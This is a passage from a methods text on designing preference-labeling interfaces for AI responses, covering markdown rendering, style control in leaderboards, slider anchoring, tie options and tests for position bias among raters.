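Chen and colleagues checked their scores against human judgment by showing people pairs of rendered responses with a button for switching to the raw text. The button makes sense in a study of markdown quality. In ordinary preference labeling, it would have the same drawback as "show more", because raters could judge the same pair from different displays.

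There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that randomly shows people the same markdown either raw or rendered. The closest is a small test in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), in which two annotators judged 30 pairs of responses with the same content, one formatted in markdown and the other written as plain prose. On average, they chose the markdown version 57% of the time.

With 60 verdicts, chance alone would typically move that share by about 6.5 percentage points, so the result is consistent with anything from no preference to a strong preference of nearly 70%. An 80% chance of distinguishing 57% from an even split would require about 400 independent verdicts.

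Soumik mainly wanted to compare people with language models that act as judges. Four of the five models chose markdown in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and Soumik concludes that the models are biased and that markdown has no real readability advantage. Bias is plausible, since at least some of the models favored markdown far more than the annotators did, but two annotators and 30 pairs are too few to establish that markdown doesn't make answers easier to read. The models' preference was strongest on technical questions and weakest on creative writing, and Soumik acknowledges that structure may really help readers of technical answers.

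Turning a list into paragraphs changes its sentences as well as its markdown symbols, so the test compares two styles of writing. A designer therefore can't use the 57% result to predict what would happen if the software stopped rendering markdown.

### Reading code or running it

For code, the choice of display can matter much more. An interface can show the source code of two programs, or run them and show what they do.

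*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that does both. A user asks for a program, two anonymous models write one each, and the site runs them. The user can then click through the web pages or games, edit the code and vote. Like the code editor in *Copilot Arena*, the site holds back the results until both are ready.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a photo gallery website. Both models' code looks reasonable, but when it runs, one program produces a working, attractive grid and the other does not. To learn this from the source code alone, a rater would have to work out what each line does.

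Zhuo and colleagues used language models as judges to measure the value of running the code. They asked 15 models to predict whether each of about 4,700 votes from the site was for A, B or neither. Each model made every prediction twice, first from the conversation and code alone, then with the programs' output, such as screenshots, added. Thirteen of the 15 did better with the output. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on requests for diagrams rose from 55.0% to 71.8%. But InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to instability in handling images and text together.

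The users had seen the programs run before they voted, so the improvement suggests that the output contained something that influenced their votes and that most of the models couldn't work out from the code. It doesn't show how people would have voted on the code alone. Testing that would require showing some people only the code and letting others run it.

Running the code has drawbacks too. A web page can look good and still be insecure or hard to modify, and a user who only clicks around in it may never find out. Programmers often care about how the code reads. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' choices with those of 13 automated judges. When the code was a suggestion for the developer's own file, developers gave more weight to clarity than the judges did and less to whether the code worked as intended. In coding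 chats, developers preferred shorter explanations, while the judges preferred longer ones.

A company whose tool inserts code into programmers' files therefore has good reason to show raters the source code. For a tool that builds websites for people who never read code, the running result is closer to what customers will judge.

The software that runs the programs can also favor a model. If it lacks a library that one model often uses, that model's programs crash whichever side of the screen they appear on. BigCodeArena installs the required packages automatically and supports eight environments for running code. Zhuo and colleagues recalculated the rankings using only pairs in which both models had used the same environment or the same programming language, and the order stayed broadly the same. But they had already excluded conversations in which no code ran, and those may include some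 of these crashes.

### Style control, step by step

Instead of changing the display, an analyst can try to remove the influence of formatting from the votes afterwards. The best-known method is style control, which LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, introduced in its August 2024 post *Does style matter?*. The post opens with the question of why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

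Style control adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

1. For each response, count the tokens (the pieces of words that language models work with), headings, bold phrases and list items.
2. For each of these features, divide the difference between the two responses by their total. If *a* and *b* are the counts for the left and right responses, this gives (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*). Lengths of 500 and 520 tokens give −0.02, while lengths of 20 and 40 give −0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.
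3. Rescale each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the votes.
4. Fit the models' scores together with one weight, *γ*, for each feature.
5. Rank the models by their scores alone.

The equation for the fourth step is

$$\text{log-odds that left wins} = s_{\text{left}} - s_{\text{right}} + \gamma_{\text{length}} z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_{\text{headings}} z_{\text{headings}} + \gamma_{\text{bold}} z_{\text{bold}} + \gamma_{\text{lists}} z_{\text{lists}}$$

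where each *z* is a rescaled difference from the third step. When all four are zero, only the scores remain. A model's adjusted score therefore estimates how it would do against opponents whose responses matched its own in length and formatting.

LMSYS called length the dominant factor, estimating its weight at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If two models are otherwise equal, a response that is one standard deviation longer wins 56.2% of the time, and one with a standard deviation more bold text wins 50.5% of the time.

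Suppose model M beats model N by 0.30 in log-odds, or 57.4% of the time, and M's responses are longer by one standard deviation on average. Style control attributes 0.249 of that lead to length, which leaves M with an adjusted lead of about 0.05, or a 51.3% win rate.

The weights depend on which features the analyst includes. When LMSYS left out length, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the weight for bold from 0.019 to 0.056. Longer answers usually contain more of both, so these weights then included part of the effect of length.

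Adjusting for style dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th in the rankings and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Length had by far the largest weight, but it wasn't the most important factor for every model. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while adjusting for markdown alone moved it to 8th.

The regression can separate a model's strength from its style only because the same model formats some answers more heavily than others. If M does better against N on prompts where M's answer is unusually long, the regression gives length a positive weight. It then applies that weight to the average difference in length between M and N. This assumes that an extra standard deviation of length has the same effect on every kind of prompt, and whether it comes from variation within one model's answers or from the average difference between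 models. The developers who preferred short explanations in coding chats are a reason to doubt this assumption.

Arena later extended the method to emoji and tone, and calls the new version sentiment control. A language model sorts each chatbot's tone into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

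Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to users who ask the chatbot to insult them. In those conversations, the user probably asked for a harsh tone, so adjusting for tone would penalize a model for following instructions.

### What 137,113 French votes show

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a preprint dated 30 September, is the most thorough study of formatting and human votes. It analyzes French-language votes, excluding ties, from Compar:IA, the comparison site that the French government launched publicly in October 2024. Its main formatting analysis covers 137,113 votes on 116 models.

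Zilinskas and colleagues first had to work out what text each user had in front of them when voting. Users can continue a conversation after they vote, and in 11.2% of cases they did. A 300-word answer that won a vote might therefore be recorded as part of a 900-word conversation. The researchers joined only the messages each model had sent before the vote, and measured length and formatting in that text. They also removed the hidden reasoning that some models produce before an answer. This left the text the site had delivered, though the data can't show how much of it the user read.

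They then fitted a model much like the one from LMSYS, but used raw differences instead of relative ones. Four extra bold phrases therefore count four times as much as one, whatever the total, so the weights from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

The next table shows how much a response's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its opponent. The last column uses the 127,092 votes with every measurement available.

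| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

A 19.0% increase in the odds turns an even match into a 54.3% win rate, and an 11.0% increase turns it into 52.6%. On the smaller sample of 127,092 votes, the figure for bold was 20.4% before adding length and language, so the change of sample doesn't explain the fall from 19.0% to 11.0%.

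The figures shrink from left to right because the features occur together. An answer with many bold phrases tends to be long and to contain lists, so testing one feature alone also picks up the effects of the others. In the last column, the figure for lists is no longer distinguishable from zero.

Length itself raised the odds by 8.3%, but vocabulary had a larger effect. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the share of different words in each 50-word stretch, and one standard deviation more variety went with 16.8% higher odds. This measure is almost unrelated to length or formatting, and the result held when they excluded common function words or capitalized words such as names. The result could still reflect answers that are more specific to the topic.

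In conversations with a single question, one standard deviation more bold went with 30.1% higher odds of being preferred, compared with 7.4% when the user had asked two or more. (This analysis limits the influence of extreme differences, so its figures don't average to 19.0%.) People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what a model can do. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or standards.

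The effect of code blocks also depended on the type of task. An increase of one standard deviation in code blocks raised the odds by 13.1% on requests for code and lowered them by 6.1% on writing tasks. The overall figure near zero therefore averages over opposite effects. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks with simple keyword rules that they hadn't validated, so these numbers are rough. They still suggest that using one weight for all prompts corrects some votes too much and others too little.

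Adjusting for formatting alone left the ranking similar overall, but some models moved a long way:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after adjusting for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 15 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 3 | 24 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 9 | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 |

With length and language included in the adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose by 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. On the live site, which uses more recent data and its own adjustment, turning on style control in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st.

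The features behind these large moves barely help predict a single vote. Formatting and the models' identities together predicted 63.5% of votes correctly, and adding length and language raised this only to 64.2%. But a small advantage on every vote adds up over thousands of votes, and many models' scores are close enough for it to change their order.

The researchers could not identify users, so a few very active people could strongly influence the results. The estimates for bold and vocabulary stayed about the same when the researchers used only randomly paired models, and the margins of error changed little when they accounted for weekly variation.

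### Bias or a service to the reader

Whether to adjust for style depends on why raters prefer formatted responses. They may be impressed by a response's tidy appearance regardless of its content. Or they may find a well-organized answer more useful, in which case the preference is as legitimate as one for clear sentences.

There is good evidence that formatting can help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues in teaching materials helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those people were learning rather than choosing between two answers, but a rater looking for the advice on bleach may benefit in much the same way. In the carpet example, bold type on Y's warning makes the user more likely to notice the most important sentence.

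Bold type helps bad advice as much as good advice. Models also learn formatting easily. When Chen and colleagues trained Baichuan2-13B on 1,600 well-formatted answers, its score for markdown rose from 0.171 to 0.73, nearly the level of GPT-4-turbo. Its knowledge probably didn't improve nearly as much. If formatting wins votes, developers have an easy way to raise a model's rank. Automated judges reward formatting too. In examples from *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), GPT-4 reversed its choice once the losing answer had bold type or lists.

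Comparisons with benchmarks that have right answers do not settle whether adjusting for formatting improves the ranking. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the Compar:IA rankings with seven of these benchmarks. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. The raw ranking also agreed slightly better than the formatting-adjusted one with the other six. None of the seven differences between these two rankings was clearly larger than chance, and each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models.

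Adjusting for formatting slightly improved agreement with Arena's rankings, but again the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. Arena's rankings also come from human votes, so they aren't an independent test of quality.

The study therefore gives no evidence that adjusted rankings measure capability better, but it also doesn't show that formatting is harmless. Models with higher raw ratings tend to format more (correlation 0.60), perhaps because companies that build strong models also train them to format their answers well. The raw ranking could then agree well with the benchmarks even if every vote won by formatting were a mistake. The comparison with the Epoch index also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models that moved most on the live site.

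What to adjust for depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. If a company wants to know which model its users will like and its product renders markdown, the raw votes are more relevant. If the product reads answers aloud, headings are useless and an adjusted ranking is a better guide, though still a rough one. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point, that correcting an automated judge for a feature people also value can make it match human preferences less well.

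Adjusting for length has the same problem. An answer that covers more of the question is usually longer, so the adjustment removes some credit for completeness. LMSYS acknowledged this in its original post, giving the example of a model whose answers are longer and more accurate because it explains its reasoning.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and stating which features the adjustment removes. This seems right, because a model that ranks 3rd in one and 24th in the other owes much of its position to those features, and readers can decide whether they care about them. If a model's rank barely changes, the dispute over adjustment hardly matters for it.

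### Separating the display from the writing

A designer can't use either ranking to decide whether to render markdown, because the regressions behind them can't separate the effect of the display from that of the writing. If a site renders bold type in every response, its data contain no votes in which a user saw the same phrases between asterisks instead.

Suppose that rendered bold type adds *r* to a response's log-odds per standard deviation. Suppose also that responses with more bold type tend to have better content, worth *k* per standard deviation, in ways that the other features don't capture. The regression then estimates roughly their sum:

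$$\gamma_{\text{bold}} \approx r + k$$

The 11.0% figure from Compar:IA corresponds to a *γ* of 0.104. This could come entirely from the display (*r* = 0.104, *k* = 0) or entirely from the content (*r* = 0, *k* = 0.104). Rendering could also add 0.2 while answers with a lot of bold are slightly worse. All three explanations predict the same votes. More votes make the estimate of *r* + *k* more precise, but they can't separate *r* from *k*, just as they can't separate position from quality when one model always appears on the left.

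Adding more features to the regression helps only if they capture how the responses differ in content. The most important differences, such as whether the advice is correct, are hard to measure automatically.

An experiment can separate the two by keeping the words the same and changing only the display. In the carpet example, every rater would compare X with Y, but the software would randomly choose one of three versions of Y and balance the sides within each. The percentages here are invented:

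| Version of Y | What the rater sees | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered | Headings, bold type and a list | 60% |
| Stripped | The same words and line breaks, without symbols | 55% |
| Raw | The same words with hash signs and asterisks | 52% |

In log-odds, Y leads by 0.41 when the markdown is rendered, 0.20 when it is stripped and 0.08 when it is shown raw. The 0.20 comes from the words and their arrangement in lines. From that baseline, rendering adds 0.21 and showing the raw symbols subtracts 0.12. Raters are randomly assigned to versions, so the quality of Y's content can't explain these differences.

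Such an experiment would need about 2,100 independent votes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of rendering as large as the 19.0% figure for bold, and about 5,800 for one as small as the 11.0% figure. A busy comparison site could collect that many fairly quickly. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomized trials on length and markdown. Zilinskas and colleagues call for sites to vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers, and predict that this would change choices more after one question than in longer conversations.

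This would measure the effect of rendering but wouldn't show whether that effect is a bias, since raters might choose the rendered version because it helped them find the warning. To test that, a researcher could use pairs in which one response contains a planted mistake, such as advice to use bleach on wool. If raters catch the mistake more often when both responses are rendered than when both are stripped, rendering helps them judge. If they overlook it more often when only the faulty response is rendered, they are favoring that response for its appearance. Both could be true, in which case a designer would do best to render both responses and be wary of comparing a model that formats heavily with one that doesn't.

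## Setting the answer scale and its starting point

After comparing two responses, raters have to enter their opinion with the control the designer chose. If a rater thinks Y's carpet advice is slightly better than X's, the record may contain "Y", "Y slightly better", "tie" or +8, depending on the control.

### Buttons, grades and lines

The simplest control, used in *Too Good to Be Real?*, is a pair of buttons, one for each response. Some designers add a third button for a tie. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who find two options equally good from people who don't know which they prefer. All six interfaces tested in the study therefore had an "I don't know" button.

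Graded options also record how strong a preference is. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people compared two screen designs by pressing a key from 1 (A much better) to 4 (B much better), with no neutral option.

A slider is a line with a handle that the rater drags. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) used sliders to compare pairs of AI-written reports on qualities such as trustworthiness and unexpectedness. A click-to-mark line looks similar but is empty until the rater clicks on it. Survey researchers call this a visual analogue scale, though some use that name for sliders too. *Visual Decoding Operators* (2026) combined the two in a slider with no starting position, so people clicked anywhere on the line to begin and then dragged.

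DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, reviewed the survey literature and found that two-point scales usually do worse than longer ones. But adding more options doesn't necessarily improve a scale. Results differ on whether the best number is five to seven, seven to ten, or eleven, and some studies found no difference.

In *Slider versus Likert scales*, Vollbracht, Ottenstein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 406 people to report their moods for three weeks on either a five-point scale or a slider from −50 to 50 with no starting position. They found no significant difference in reliability or validity, so the slider's 96 extra positions seem to have added little.

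### What a handle does before anyone moves it

A slider whose handle starts at a preset value suggests an answer. People who start from a given value often adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The preset value is also the easiest answer to give, because a tired rater can leave the handle where it is. The software then stores the same number for a rater who skipped the question as for one who meant that answer.

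This seems to have happened in PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote prompts and rated up to four responses to each opening prompt. Every response had its own slider, from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on it or on their earlier scores.

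The scores are smooth except for spikes at 1, 50 and 100. Kirk and colleagues attribute the spike at 50 to people not moving the slider, but some people may have meant to choose 50. *Response Style Characterization for Repeated Measures Using the Visual Analogue Scale* (2024) found a preference for the middle among Japanese participants even though the scale had no midpoint mark. The software would have to log whether each person touched the handle to distinguish deliberate 50s from unmoved sliders.

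An untouched slider can change which response wins. If a response deserves 70 but the rater leaves it at 50, it loses to one the rater moved to 60. In PRISM, the model with the highest score also continued the conversation, and the software broke ties at random, so two untouched sliders could result in the software picking that model at random.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same people, had 530 of them both rank four models and rate each from 0 to 100. The rankings provide a check on the ratings. If someone ranks one model first and another last but gives both exactly 50, the ratings are suspect.

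Designers can make raters move the handle before they continue, but then the preset value becomes the hardest one to give, because a rater who agrees with it has to drag the handle away and back. Vollbracht and colleagues cite an experiment by Funke in which people chose the midpoint less often on a slider than on a row of options. Funke attributed this to the handle starting at the midpoint.

If the software instead treats an untouched handle as a missing answer, it loses the answers closest to the starting point. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, and the handle starts at "A much better". If 15 of the raters who prefer A leave it there because it already matches their opinion, the software records 45 votes for A and 40 for B. A's share falls from 60% to 53%, even though the handle started at A's end of the scale.

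### A known percentage and an unfamiliar illness

Surveys and health research provide better evidence about starting points than preference labeling does. None of the experiments below involved comparing AI responses.

Angelike and Reips (2026), in *Measurement error is lower for visual analogue scales than for slider scales*, asked 222 people to show where percentages such as 25% or 80% would fall on an unmarked line from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned each person to a click-to-mark line or to one of four sliders. Three sliders had a thin handle that started on the left, in the center or on the right. The fourth was the standard web slider, with a large handle in the center. The researchers turned off clicking on the sliders, so people had to drag the handles.

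| Control | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Click-to-mark line | 2.72 |
| Slider starting in the center | 3.35 |
| Slider starting on the right | 3.54 |
| Slider starting on the left | 3.80 |
| Standard web slider | 3.88 |

The sliders' average error was 3.66, which was 0.94 points higher than for the click-to-mark line. The difference is statistically significant but small, and much of it is probably individual error. The differences among the sliders were no larger than chance would produce, but with about 44 people per slider, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than a point.

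But it would have detected strong anchoring. The percentages averaged 50, so if people had moved every answer a quarter of the way toward a handle on the left, their average error would have been at least 12.5 points. In this task, people knew exactly which number they wanted to enter, so the handle had little chance to influence them.

Starting position made more difference in a 2015 experiment by Buskirk and colleagues, which compared sliders with buttons on phones, tablets and computers. It was the only study of starting position and data quality that DeCastellarnau found. People left more questions unanswered when the slider's handle started in the middle or on the right than when it started on the left. Their answers also showed more response-style bias, meaning habits such as favoring the ends or the middle of a scale. A handle on the left may look more like an unanswered question.

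The strongest evidence of anchoring comes from a task in which people had no ready answer. Augestad, Stavem and colleagues (2016), in *Influenced from the start*, asked people in Norway how bad various states of illness would be, using a method called time trade-off. Each person chose between two lives:

- Life A was 10 to 20 years in full health.
- Life B was 10 years in full health, followed by 10 years of illness.

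The software lengthened or shortened Life A, usually by a year at a time, until the person found the two lives equally good. If that happened at 16 years, the 10 years of illness were worth 6 healthy years, which gives a value of 0.6 on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

The researchers randomly assigned 484 people to one of 11 starting lengths for Life A, from 10 to 20 years, and each person valued eight illnesses. With everyone included, values were 0.37 higher when Life A started at 20 years than when it started at 10. The difference was 0.19 after the researchers excluded people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task.

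The exclusions may have hidden part of the effect. One rule removed people who valued every illness at or below zero, which was more likely with a low starting point. The researchers excluded 28% of people in each of the two groups with the lowest starting points and 4% in each of the two with the highest.

When Augestad and colleagues left out answers given at the first step, the estimated effect fell by only about 0.03. This suggests that little of the effect came from people accepting the first offer to finish sooner. The starting point also affected how many steps people needed to reach a given answer, so fatigue may have contributed.

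A rater comparing two AI responses is somewhere between these two tasks. If one response is plainly wrong, the rater knows what to answer, and the handle's starting position probably matters little. If the two are close, the rater has to turn a vague impression into a number. Augestad and colleagues note that anchoring tends to be stronger when people find a task unfamiliar or don't feel involved in it, as may be the case for many paid raters.

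### A pull of one quarter

The time trade-off results give a rough idea of how strong the pull might be. Moving the starting point by one unit moved the answer by 0.19 or 0.37, depending on the exclusions. As an illustration, take a value between these and suppose that

$$\text{recorded answer} = 0.75 \times \text{true preference} + 0.25 \times \text{starting point}$$

The scale runs from −50 (A much better) to +50 (B much better), with A on the left. If a rater's true preference is +20 and the handle starts in the center, the rater records 0.75 × 20, or +15. If the handle starts at the A end, the rater records 15 − 12.5, or +2.5.

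If the responses swap sides but the handle still starts on the left, which is now the B end, the rater's answer is 27.5 points in favor of B. The average of +2.5 and +27.5 is +15, the same as with a central start. Averaging removes the shift toward the left, but the measured preference is still a quarter smaller than it should be.

| True preference | Central start | Left start, A on the left | Left start, B on the left | Average of both orders |
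|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +15 | +2.5 | +27.5 | +15 |
| +10 | +7.5 | −5 | +20 | +7.5 |
| −20 | −15 | −27.5 | −2.5 | −15 |

In the second row, a rater who prefers B appears to prefer A when A is on the left. This happens for any true preference for B below about 17. Averaging the two answers recovers the right winner only if the analyst keeps the numbers, because recording just a winner for each answer would give one vote to A and one to B.

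Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the models if the pull is the same for every pair, but it affects any rule with a fixed cutoff. If a project keeps only preferences of at least 20 points, it will discard a true preference of 25 that the rater records as 18.75.

Randomizing the starting point also removes the shift on average, but it leaves the shrinkage and adds noise. If the handle is equally likely to start anywhere on the line, a pull of one quarter typically moves an answer by about 7 points.

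Random starts let the designer measure the pull. If the true preference is +20 and A is on the left, raters answer +2.5 when the handle starts at −50 and +27.5 when it starts at +50. Moving the start by 100 points moves the answer by 25, so the pull is 25%. Dividing the average answer, +15, by 0.75 then gives the true preference, +20.

This correction is accurate only if the pull is constant. Suppose the pull is 50% on close pairs and zero on clear ones, for an average of 25%. With a central start, raters record a true +10 as +5, which the correction raises only to about +7. They record a true +40 accurately, but the correction raises it to +53, past the end of the scale. Augestad and colleagues doubt that researchers can correct such data after collecting them, because nobody knows what each person would have answered without the anchor.

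Leaving the handle out is easier. A click-to-mark line has no starting value, and neither does a row of graded buttons with none selected. A project that already has a slider can hide the handle until the rater clicks on the line, so that the middle is as easy to choose as anywhere else. These designs also avoid dragging, which can change who supplies the labels by making some raters quit. Angelike and Reips cite a web survey in which the odds of quitting were 6.9 times higher with sliders than with ordinary buttons, especially among people with less education.

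### Whether to allow a tie

Designers who leave out the tie button usually want to stop raters from avoiding hard decisions. Survey researchers disagree about neutral options for similar reasons, as DeCastellarnau describes. Some argue that a neutral option encourages people to save effort, while others argue that leaving it out forces people to give answers they don't believe. Most of the studies she reviews find that a neutral option affects data quality, but they don't show which design is better for comparing texts.

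Whether forcing a choice helps depends on what undecided raters do. Suppose 1,000 judgments follow the earlier split, in which 40% clearly prefer X, 20% clearly prefer Y and 40% can't decide. With a tie button, X leads by 200 votes out of 600, and chance would typically move that lead by about 24 votes. Without the button, if the undecided raters' guesses split evenly, X still leads by about 200, but chance typically moves the lead by about 32, so the extra votes weaken the evidence.

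Undecided raters may still have a faint preference, though, and forcing them to choose can reveal it. In this example, if more than about 57% of their choices go to X, the forced votes give stronger evidence for X than the votes with ties left out. Below that, the tie button gives stronger evidence. A pilot can estimate this percentage by asking raters who choose a tie to pick a response anyway, with each response shown equally often on each side.

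A tie is also different from not knowing. A rater who doesn't know whether bleach damages a wool carpet may choose "tie" when X and Y give opposite answers, even though following one of them would ruin the carpet. A separate "can't judge" button lets the designer send that pair to someone who knows about textiles. The evidence on offering "don't know" in surveys is mixed, according to DeCastellarnau, and setting it apart visually from the other answers can change how people respond. It therefore makes sense to choose the layout of these buttons before a project starts and keep it the same throughout.

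### Changing the question on purpose

The wording above the buttons can also influence every rater, and some researchers want to use this deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could change how people choose without changing what those people want. Participants compared routes in a driving game rather than texts. The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

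People can judge such a route in at least two ways. Suppose one vehicle collects two coins while driving away from its destination, and another heads straight for the destination but hasn't reached it yet. The first has more points so far (a higher *partial return*), while the second's route reflects better decisions (lower *regret*). Many learning algorithms are designed as if people choose the route with more points so far. If people actually choose the route with better decisions, the algorithm can produce a wrong estimate of what they value.

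The researchers taught everyone the game's scoring and then tried to move people toward one standard or the other. In the first experiment, they showed each route's points or its regret on screen, without telling people to use the figures. In others, they trained people to apply a standard, then tested them in the same game or a different one. In the last experiment in the table, they changed only the question. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect.

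| Change | People with the change / without it | Moved toward points so far? | Moved toward better decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | 39 or 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in the same game | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in a different game | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| New question | 9 / 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, but could be chance |

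The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the effect of the wording relatively small. The p-value also overstates the evidence for this effect, because the test compares individual labels, and each group's labels came from only nine people.

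New wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle was likely to end up. Most clearly, the question shifted people toward judging the quality of the decisions, which a different question was meant to do.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that designers should use these effects. Every algorithm that learns from choices must assume something about how people choose, and changing the screen may be easier than finding an assumption that fits everyone. Even with a perfect description of human choice, they add, a developer might prefer people to follow a simpler rule that the algorithm can learn from more efficiently. In their experiments, the new questions led more often to learned scoring rules that produced nearly optimal driving. Training people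 to choose by the points earned so far changed their choices as intended but made the learned rules worse.

The case is harder to make for AI responses. The researchers knew the game's true scoring, so they could check whether a change helped, but most prompts have no known scoring to check against. They also acknowledge that most preference training for language models concerns single responses, where the difference between their two standards largely disappears.

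The question's wording could still affect comparisons of text in other ways. Asking "Which advice would be safer to follow?" would probably move raters toward Y, which warns against bleach, while "Which answer would you rather read?" might move them toward X. Counterbalancing would not remove either effect.

A vaguer question doesn't avoid the problem. When the researchers simply asked people which path they preferred, their choices fit the decision-making standard better than the points standard that most algorithms assume. Designers therefore have good reason to match the wording to the labels' purpose and to store the wording with the labels, so that nobody later combines answers to different questions.

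## Testing an interface for shared bias

Raters can agree perfectly and still share a bias, so a designer has to change something about the screen and see whether the answers change too. The four tests below are listed from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Extra cost | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count wins by position under random order | Storing where each response appeared | A lean that most raters share | Opposite leans that cancel out, and effects attached to the response |
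| Repeat pairs with the sides swapped | A second judgment of some pairs | Shared leans and, with enough repeats, individual ones | Effects attached to the response |
| Show two identical responses | Judgments that can't serve as labels | Leans when quality offers no guidance, and the pull of a slider | Effects attached to the response |
| Assign raters at random to different interfaces | A second interface and thousands of judgments | Any effect that differs between the versions | Any bias the versions have in common |

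### Counting wins by position

If left and right are assigned at random and the left option's share of wins differs from 50% by more than chance would explain, the cause must be position or something else that favors one side, such as a slider that starts toward the left.

The test needs more data than many pilots collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 53.3% share found in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, at the usual 5% significance level, a designer needs about 1,840 comparisons in which the rater picked a winner. Detecting a 51% share takes about 19,600. A pilot with 500 would detect a 53.3% share only about 31% of the time, so finding no bias in a pilot that size is weak evidence that the screen is neutral.

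Larger biases are much easier to detect. If raters choose the response in one position 56% of the time, about 540 comparisons are enough to detect it. Position matters most when the responses are close in quality, so it makes sense to count "slightly better" labels separately.

These figures assume independent answers, but one person's answers share that person's habits. The usual correction, which survey statisticians call the design effect, multiplies the sample size by

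$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of labels per rater and *ρ* is the correlation between two answers from the same rater. If raters' leans have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, *ρ* is about 0.06 on even pairs. With 100 labels from each rater, detecting 53.3% then takes about 12,800 labels from 128 people. With fewer than about 110 people, no number of labels would be enough.

A result for one kind of task may not hold for another. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested an automated judge on two political science studies. The judge favored the second statement in one study and had almost no overall lean toward either position in the other.

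### Showing the same pair the other way round

Showing each pair again with the sides swapped makes the test more sensitive, because each pair serves as its own control. If 20% of verdicts change after the swap, about 350 pairs (700 judgments) are enough to detect raters choosing one side 53.3% of the time.

The repeated pairs can also help distinguish careless answering from position bias. Suppose two projects each repeat 400 pairs with the sides swapped and no tie option, and in both projects raters choose the same item again in 80% of the pairs. Assume that raters decide each pair by following the content, guessing at random, or choosing the left side regardless of content.

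| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed** | | |
| Same response both times | 320 | 320 |
| Left both times | 40 | 70 |
| Right both times | 40 | 10 |
| **Inferred** | | |
| Raters guessed | 160 | 40 |
| Raters took the left side regardless | 0 | 60 |
| Raters followed the content | 240 | 300 |
| Would match if repeated in the same order | 320 | 380 |

Only guessing can produce "right both times" here, and it does so on a quarter of guessed pairs. Project B has ten "right both times" pairs, so it has about 40 guessed pairs. Guessing also accounts for ten of the 70 "left both times" pairs, and the other 60 come from position bias. By the same reasoning, Project A has 160 guessed pairs and no position bias.

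Raters choose the left side 50% of the time in Project A and 57.5% of the time in Project B. Project A needs more attentive raters or a tie button. Project B has better raters but needs to carefully balance the left-right order of the responses.

The last row of the table is a useful check because guessing may not explain Project A's counts. Some raters may instead have always chosen the left side on 40 pairs while others always chose the right on another 40, which would produce the same results in the swapped repeats. Repeats in the *same* order would distinguish the two explanations, since only guessers would change their answers.

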